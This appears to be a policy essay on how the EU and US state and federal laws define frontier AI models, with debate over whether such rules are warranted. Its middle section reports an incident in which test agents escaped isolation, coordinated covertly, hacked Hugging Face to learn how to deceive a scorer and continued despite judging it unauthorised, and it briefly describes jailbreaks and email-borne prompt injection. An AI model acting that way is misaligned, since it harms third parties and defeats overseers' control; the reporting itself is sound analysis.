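Biden's order told the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions for the companies that had to report to the government. Until the department did so, a placeholder applied, and it had two thresholds:

- more than 10^26 operations for models in general
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous in one field with far less training than a general one. Compute alone determined whether a model had to be reported. For a general model, the threshold was 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model could do.

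According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had reached the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order, and there was no strong technical basis for choosing it. Grok 3 passed it more than a year after that. State legislators in California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same number.

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023, the European Commission explained that it would capture the most advanced models of the day, which meant GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. American officials, by contrast, set their threshold to cover only models that did not yet exist.

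The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot get below the threshold by training with whole numbers instead of decimals. They also count the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the EU's cumulative count does.

To count as frontier under the state laws, a model must be a foundation model as well as meet the compute threshold. California defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not qualify, nor would a text-to-speech model trained with the same amount of compute.

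### The size of the developer

California's SB 53 defines the model and the company separately. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a company can qualify before it releases anything. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

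The revenue test determines how many duties a developer has, not whether its model is frontier. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer but not a large one. If a supermarket chain with $3 billion in revenue owned the start-up, the start-up would be a large frontier developer, even though almost none of the money came from AI. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large in 2027.

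SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also seems to exclude companies that only adapt someone else's model. Suppose a hospital group downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The resulting model is above the threshold because the original training counts. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and the hospital group has used a ten-thousandth of that amount.

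### The EU's rules

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", rather than "frontier", for its top class. The criteria for this class combine a comparison with the best models, a compute threshold and a decision by officials.

The central idea is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is almost the Bletchley definition. A general-purpose model can enter the class in either of two ways under Article 51:

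1. It has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable tools such as benchmarks. If its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has them.
2. The European Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission of a model above the threshold. It can argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. The obvious approach would be to show, with evidence, that the model is clearly weaker than the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as presenting systemic risks.

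The Commission can also bring a model below the threshold under the rules by designating it. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's reach as well as technical features such as its modalities. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end users also counts. The American laws have no similar criterion based on popularity. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

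High training compute is thus neither strictly necessary nor conclusive in the EU. A highly efficient model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP belongs in the class if it matches the best models, and an inefficient one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be excluded.

### The American state laws

The three state laws now define frontier models in nearly the same way, but New York's definition was originally different. Under the original RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model counted as frontier if it took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million, according to the New York State Senate's text. The definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains.

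On 27 March 2026, New York's governor signed changes to the RAISE Act that she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the act's definition of a frontier model with California's, dropping the cost floor and the rule on distillation. A small model distilled from a frontier model for $8 million would have counted as a frontier model under the original law, but under the amended law it counts only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

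New York also changed its test for developers from compute spending to revenue. The original threshold was $100 million in total compute spending across a company's frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the switch reduced the number of developers with additional obligations.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same wording. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports.

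| Law | Takes effect | Models in the class | Test for "large" developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules since August 2025 | General-purpose models that match the most advanced (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or that the Commission designates | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
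| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |

The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold itself as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

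A compute threshold meets those criteria better than a test of capabilities does, at least on simplicity and advance warning. It does much less well on outside verification, because many developers keep their compute figures secret. California's legislators also conceded in the law's opening findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

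### How SB 1047 changed with one word

Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in September 2024. Two versions of the bill show how a second criterion in a definition can widen the class if it is joined to the first by "or" and can narrow it if joined by "and".

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training met the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, or if it used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test would have kept the law relevant as training became more efficient.

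The final version replaced the performance test with a cost floor, so a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model had lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. In 2024 the cost floor excluded no model that met the compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same training would cost $70 million and the model would not be covered.

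The following hypothetical models use those prices.

| Model | Operations | Cost | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model trained at $2 an hour | 2 × 10^26 | $280 million | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient later model that performs like a 10^26 model from 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | $70 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Large model trained at $1 an hour | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | Covered | Not covered |

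*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that one version of the bill used a performance test to avoid missing powerful models that needed little compute, while the other used a cost floor to avoid burdening developers of cheap models. The final bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but changing the $100 million cost floor would have required a new statute.

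SB 53 has neither addition. Its $500 million revenue test instead protects small companies by reducing their duties, but their models still count as frontier.

### Federal proposals

No federal law defined a frontier model as of early December 2026. Several proposals would define one. The ones below all use a very large training run as the first criterion, but they differ on which companies to include.

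The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In July, they sponsored a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic has also drafted a bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) bases its account of the likely scope of Anthropic's bill on a policy framework the company published in June.

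| Proposal | Model | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Foundation model above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier: revenue above $50 million a year. Large: above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Foundation model above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier: no minimum. Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
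| Anthropic's June framework | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |

The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, not one year. Counting spending matters because an AI company can raise and spend billions before it earns much. For example, a start-up might have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earn $30 million a year, and have spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years, $500 million in each. Its three-year revenue is $90 million, so it would be a large frontier developer under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Under the Great American AI Act it would not be a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million a year. It would also fall outside Anthropic's framework.

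The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Department of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to include the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the official could not extend the Act to them without a new law.

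Federal definitions could also displace the state ones. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on catastrophic risk, and its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would two newer proposals: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.

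None of these is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has objected to anything that might hold back the industry, as the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), rules on frontier models have bipartisan support, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

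### Applying the definitions to real models

To classify a model, take the tests in this order:

1. Check that the model is broadly trained and can do many different tasks. If not, none of the four enacted laws puts it in the top class.
2. Estimate the total compute, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and compare it with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.
3. For the EU, check whether a model below 10^25 matches the most advanced models or whether the Commission has designated it. For a model above 10^25, check whether its developer has successfully rebutted the presumption.
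4. For the American states, look up the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

The next table does this for five models. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from Meta. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

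| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Among the best in late 2026? | EU presumption | State laws | Biden's compute test (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | Yes | Very probably | Probably | Probably |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes, under the biological threshold |

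GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model of 2023, but it would not count as one under any of the state laws. Its estimated training compute is only about twice the EU threshold, and an estimate made outside OpenAI, which knows the true figure, could be off by more than that.

Llama 3.1 405B can be classified with more certainty because Meta published its training compute, which is nearly four times the European threshold and well under the American one. Meta could reasonably argue today that the European presumption is rebutted, since Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced ones, and newer models are far more capable. The state laws apply model by model, so Llama 3.1 405B would stay outside them even if Meta became a frontier developer by training a larger model.

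Grok 3 meets every compute test in the table except the one for biological models, which does not apply to it. But it is no longer a frontier model in the everyday sense. Grok 4.3 had replaced it on Sexton's list by May 2026. In the three states, a model remains in the frontier class unless the law changes. Grok 3's developer, xAI, also counts as a large developer because the revenue of its owner, SpaceX, is included.

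Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly among the most capable models of late 2026, but Anthropic has not disclosed its training compute. If informal guesses about the largest models of 2026 are right, it is above both thresholds. An outsider could look for a transparency report of the kind SB 53 requires from frontier developers, but finding one would be weak evidence because developers may publish such reports voluntarily and did so before the law existed.

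Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the compute that Biden's order set as the threshold for biological models. It falls outside the European class because it models DNA and cannot do the wide range of tasks expected of a general-purpose model. Its compute is also only about 1/45 of the threshold in the American state laws. Trump has revoked Biden's order, and neither the state laws nor the June and July federal texts set a lower threshold for biological models, although all of them list help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks they are meant to prevent.

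### Verdicts for the six examples

The verdicts apply to the main model in each product. The specialised tools would not qualify even with more compute, because they would still not be general-purpose. An image generator could in theory qualify, since the European Commission usually treats large ones as general-purpose, but it would need either at least 100 times the compute of the borderline image model on the Commission's list or a designation by the Commission.

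| System | Among the most capable general-purpose models? | EU class with systemic risk? | Frontier model under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No |
| Text-to-speech system | No | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | No | No | No |
| Image generator | No | Only above 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it | Only above 10^26 FLOP, and only if it counts as a foundation model |
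| Chatbot on Llama 3.1 405B | Not any more | Yes, unless Meta rebuts the presumption | No |
| Chatbot on a leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Very probably | Probably, but only the developer can confirm it |

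## Why the most capable models are singled out

The main argument for separate rules comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who in 2023 identified three problems with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers have trouble keeping models safe in use, and abilities spread quickly from one developer to many others. This was mostly a prediction at the time, but there is now direct evidence on all three, most of it about hacking. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and much of the everyday harm from AI involves ordinary models.

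The three problems are also meant to explain why rules for particular uses aren't enough. A government can regulate the AI tools that a power company buys, because it knows who runs the power grid. It has much less influence over criminals and hostile states, who might exploit an ability that even the developer didn't know about.

### Unexpected abilities

A model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but particular abilities can improve much more abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues mention several language models that suddenly became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi as they grew. Nobody can test a broad model on every task it might be good at, so a developer can miss such a change.

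A model's abilities can also improve after release. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, although its parameters stayed the same. Giving a model a search engine or a calculator can have a similar effect.

Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, because the scoring can exaggerate them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack 0.9^32 of the time, or about 3%. A better model with a 97% chance at each step finishes about 38% of the time. A gain of seven percentage points per step therefore looks like a leap when only finished attacks are counted. That leap still matters to the victim, because the attacker takes over the network only by finishing the attack.

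The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

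*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI also has a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

| Model | Corporate network completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
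| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that abilities can jump between versions of the same model, so testing only at the launch of each new model could miss some of the change.

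Both simulations are easier than real attacks because they have no active defenders, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given network access.

How much computing testers allow also affects what they find. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens, because the latest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to measure differences between them. A developer that tested a model on a small budget could easily miss an ability that an attacker with more money would find.

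It is less clear that the improvement was unforeseen. AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023 and knew it was growing quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The lead was mainly in exploiting weaknesses that someone had already described. Researchers had therefore predicted the direction correctly but got the timing wrong by months. That is a milder problem than an ability nobody predicted, but seven months is still a long time for a company that has to secure its software.

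The evidence on finding new weaknesses is more mixed. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software. They recorded 142% more serious weaknesses in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If that is right, rules for the top models cover only some of the models that can help an attacker.

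### Models that are hard to control

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around the training. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email with text telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages. The same output can also be harmless or harmful depending on its use. Persuasive writing, for example, could be for an advertisement or a propaganda campaign, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them.

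The most serious failure of control so far happened inside a developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and intended the agents running on these models to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped this isolation, compromised part of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release carried out most of the activity. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

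The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI let the research non-profit METR investigate, and two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on site. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's report did not give the number of agents, but the company said METR's figure was accurate.

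The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the answers by a shortcut, but the test's published description suggested that the scoring software would also check how they had found them.

METR told Fortune that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. It also says that its own version of the scorer never made the check in question, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on.

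OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The entry for 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff trace it to the message board but let the evaluation continue |
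| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes some repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
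| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. According to Axios, they also got into a customer's systems at the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

This incident happened during a test, so it is evidence that a model can cause harm before release and that rules applying only from release would start too late. It is poor evidence of how the models would behave in ChatGPT, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. The Washington Examiner notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within about a month.

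Ordinary security failures also contributed. OpenAI's isolation had gaps, its monitoring was inadequate, and the staff who saw the early signs did not recognise how serious they were. But the agents had to find and combine several unknown software flaws to get as far as they did, and a much weaker model in the same environment would probably have failed. A sceptic could argue that these failures call only for better security, but the case for separate rules depends only on the claim that careless testing becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

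### Abilities that spread

Training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues describe three ways an ability spreads: a developer publishes the model's parameters, a competitor reproduces the ability, or someone steals the model.

Their examples show how much the speed can vary:

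- Nvidia released StyleGAN, its generator of realistic faces, in February 2019, and researchers found fake social media accounts with its pictures later that year.
- DeepMind trained a stronger model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI had announced it.
- Meta shared the parameters of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers in 2023, and within a week people had posted them publicly.
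- An independent group took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may not be typical and that some were beneficial. For example, a free version of AlphaFold 2 is useful to biologists.

Researchers now measure the delay by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

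| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October estimate is near the top of AISI's latest range, so it is too early to say that the gap in hacking ability is steadily closing. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

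The true gaps may also be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the four-month lag in general ability would be closer to eight months. However, the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

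The lag of roughly half a year between closed and open-weight models both supports and limits the case for frontier rules. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, software companies and governments have some time to prepare before anyone can download a model that matches it. But with a lag of six to seven months, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would reach open-weight models in October or November. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend, so its abilities might take longer to spread.

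Rules for the leading developers can therefore give warning of an ability and delay its spread, but they can't contain it indefinitely. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Anderljung and colleagues so suggest that developers withhold the parameters of potentially dangerous frontier models until they can show that release is safe. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. They also consider open release generally valuable, because it lowers costs and lets academics examine large models.

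### Practical reasons to start with developers

Several arguments for separate rules don't depend on the risk of catastrophe. One is that a single model can be part of thousands of products. Suppose a model tends to obey instructions hidden in emails, and 5,000 companies have built assistants on it. The developer can reduce the problem for all of them at once, whereas each company might not notice it. The products still need their own testing, because a company that connects its assistant to a bank account creates a risk that the developer could not have tested for.

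The most capable models also come from few developers. Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 named only seven companies, few enough that a regulator could realistically get to know them well. This matters to the EU's AI Office because it has few staff to enforce the rules. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argues that the office should concentrate on the providers of the most capable models. The office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The European Commission has asked for 38 more.

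If the 34 compliance staff concentrated on models above the threshold for systemic risk, they would have about one each, based on Epoch AI's mid-2025 counts. They would have about six each if they covered every model above the threshold for general-purpose models.

Developers also have most of the evidence about their models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are in the best position to invent safety measures, but that their interests differ from the public's and that regulators lack expertise and information. It therefore recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and supervising developers closely. More specific rules can follow once regulators know enough to write them.

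The Hugging Face incident shows how outsiders rely on a company for information. METR's investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work only because OpenAI provided them, and OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether they encouraged the agents to persist. When a company has no legal duty to disclose, the public learns what the company chooses to publish or what a victim finds out. In this case, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

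It is also hard to keep experts outside the companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that a member of its writing group has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

### The biology trial

Almost every argument for frontier rules mentions help with biological weapons, but the best experiment on the subject found that access to language models had little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the work needed to produce a virus.

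The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

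So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. The percentages represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement than against a moderate one.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so its participants used models that are now more than a year old. It also doesn't show how much models help trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might benefit from advice that a beginner could not use. Even so, it gives a good reason to distrust predictions based only on written tests, because a beginner can fail at laboratory work even with help from a model that answers questions about laboratory methods very well.

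### Harms from ordinary models

Much of the harm that AI already does requires no frontier model. For example, a fraudster can use a cloned voice to phone someone's parents and ask for money. VALL-E, a text-to-speech model that can clone a voice from a three-second sample, is not general-purpose.

The FBI's *2025 Internet Crime Report* counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. These figures cover every kind of AI-related scam, including fake investment schemes, so they don't measure voice-cloning fraud alone. Victims usually can't tell which model a criminal used, and some of the scams may have involved text from leading chatbots. Many victims also never report the crime or realise that AI was involved.

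Cloned voices have also been used for purposes other than theft. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

AI-generated sexual images of real people are another example. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to "undress" people in photographs. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year. That figure shows how widely available the tools had become, though it doesn't measure how many images were made or how many people were victims. People can adapt image models such as Stable Diffusion to make these pictures and run them on a home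 computer. Training such models can take far less compute than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Large AI companies can cause the same harm. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. Grok's developer, xAI, also builds frontier language models. But image editing caused the harm, and much smaller companies can offer that too, so rules based on the most advanced abilities would be a poor way to prevent it.

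None of this contradicts the case for frontier rules, because a country can regulate both. Anderljung and colleagues say that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy and that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. But legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so work on hypothetical biological weapons leaves less time for work on cloned voices. Frontier rules are easiest to defend where they deal with harms that laws on fraud, privacy and sexual abuse would not prevent, such as an attack by a developer's own agents.

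### The objection to the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term "frontier AI" itself. Gina Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (2024), argues that people should reject it because the metaphor recalls colonial expansion. Settlers described the American frontier as empty land open to anyone bold enough to take it, although other people already lived there. Applied to AI, the word can make companies sound like explorers and hide the writers, artists and low-paid data workers whose material and labour those companies use.

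The metaphor may also affect policy. People expect to push a frontier forward, so the term can make ever larger models seem inevitable and slower or more specialised development seem backward. It also draws attention to what the next model might do and away from people whom existing models have already harmed. The figures on fraud and sexual images provide some support for this criticism.

The case for separate rules does not depend on the word "frontier", though. The EU's law sets such rules without using it, and replacing it with "most capable" in the American laws would remove the metaphor without changing any duties. Helfrich's criticism is therefore more persuasive as advice about language and priorities than as an argument against the laws.

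### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A new ability in a laboratory has little effect until companies build products around it and people change how they work. Hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes have serious consequences adopt new tools especially slowly, which gives society time to adapt.

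They also think that the model is often the wrong place to prevent misuse. A model that writes a polite email asking someone to open a document lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a colleague or a criminal. An email provider can examine the sender's address, the link and thousands of similar messages. On this view, spam filters may do more to stop AI-written scams than any restriction on the model.

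Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. They warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and make safety fragile, because it would depend on those companies never losing control. The short lag of open-weight models strengthens this argument. If everyone can get equivalent models within about half a year, society will need the downstream defences anyway.

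The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for both sides. It shows that slow adoption does not always delay harm, since the agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had adopted the research model. AISI's results also suggest that attackers could quickly start using an improved hacking model, because they have no safety regulations to satisfy. But better isolation, better monitoring and quicker responses to warnings, the familiar methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would probably have stopped the incident.

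Their practical proposals overlap with frontier laws more than their theory suggests. They support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because both reduce uncertainty about the risks. They would strongly oppose licences for developing models or broad limits on open release. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far governments should go beyond disclosure.

### The fear of protecting incumbents

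A third group of critics thinks frontier rules will mainly help the companies that already lead the industry. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying in ways that could leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta had its own commercial interest, because it was releasing open-weight models that stricter rules might have limited.

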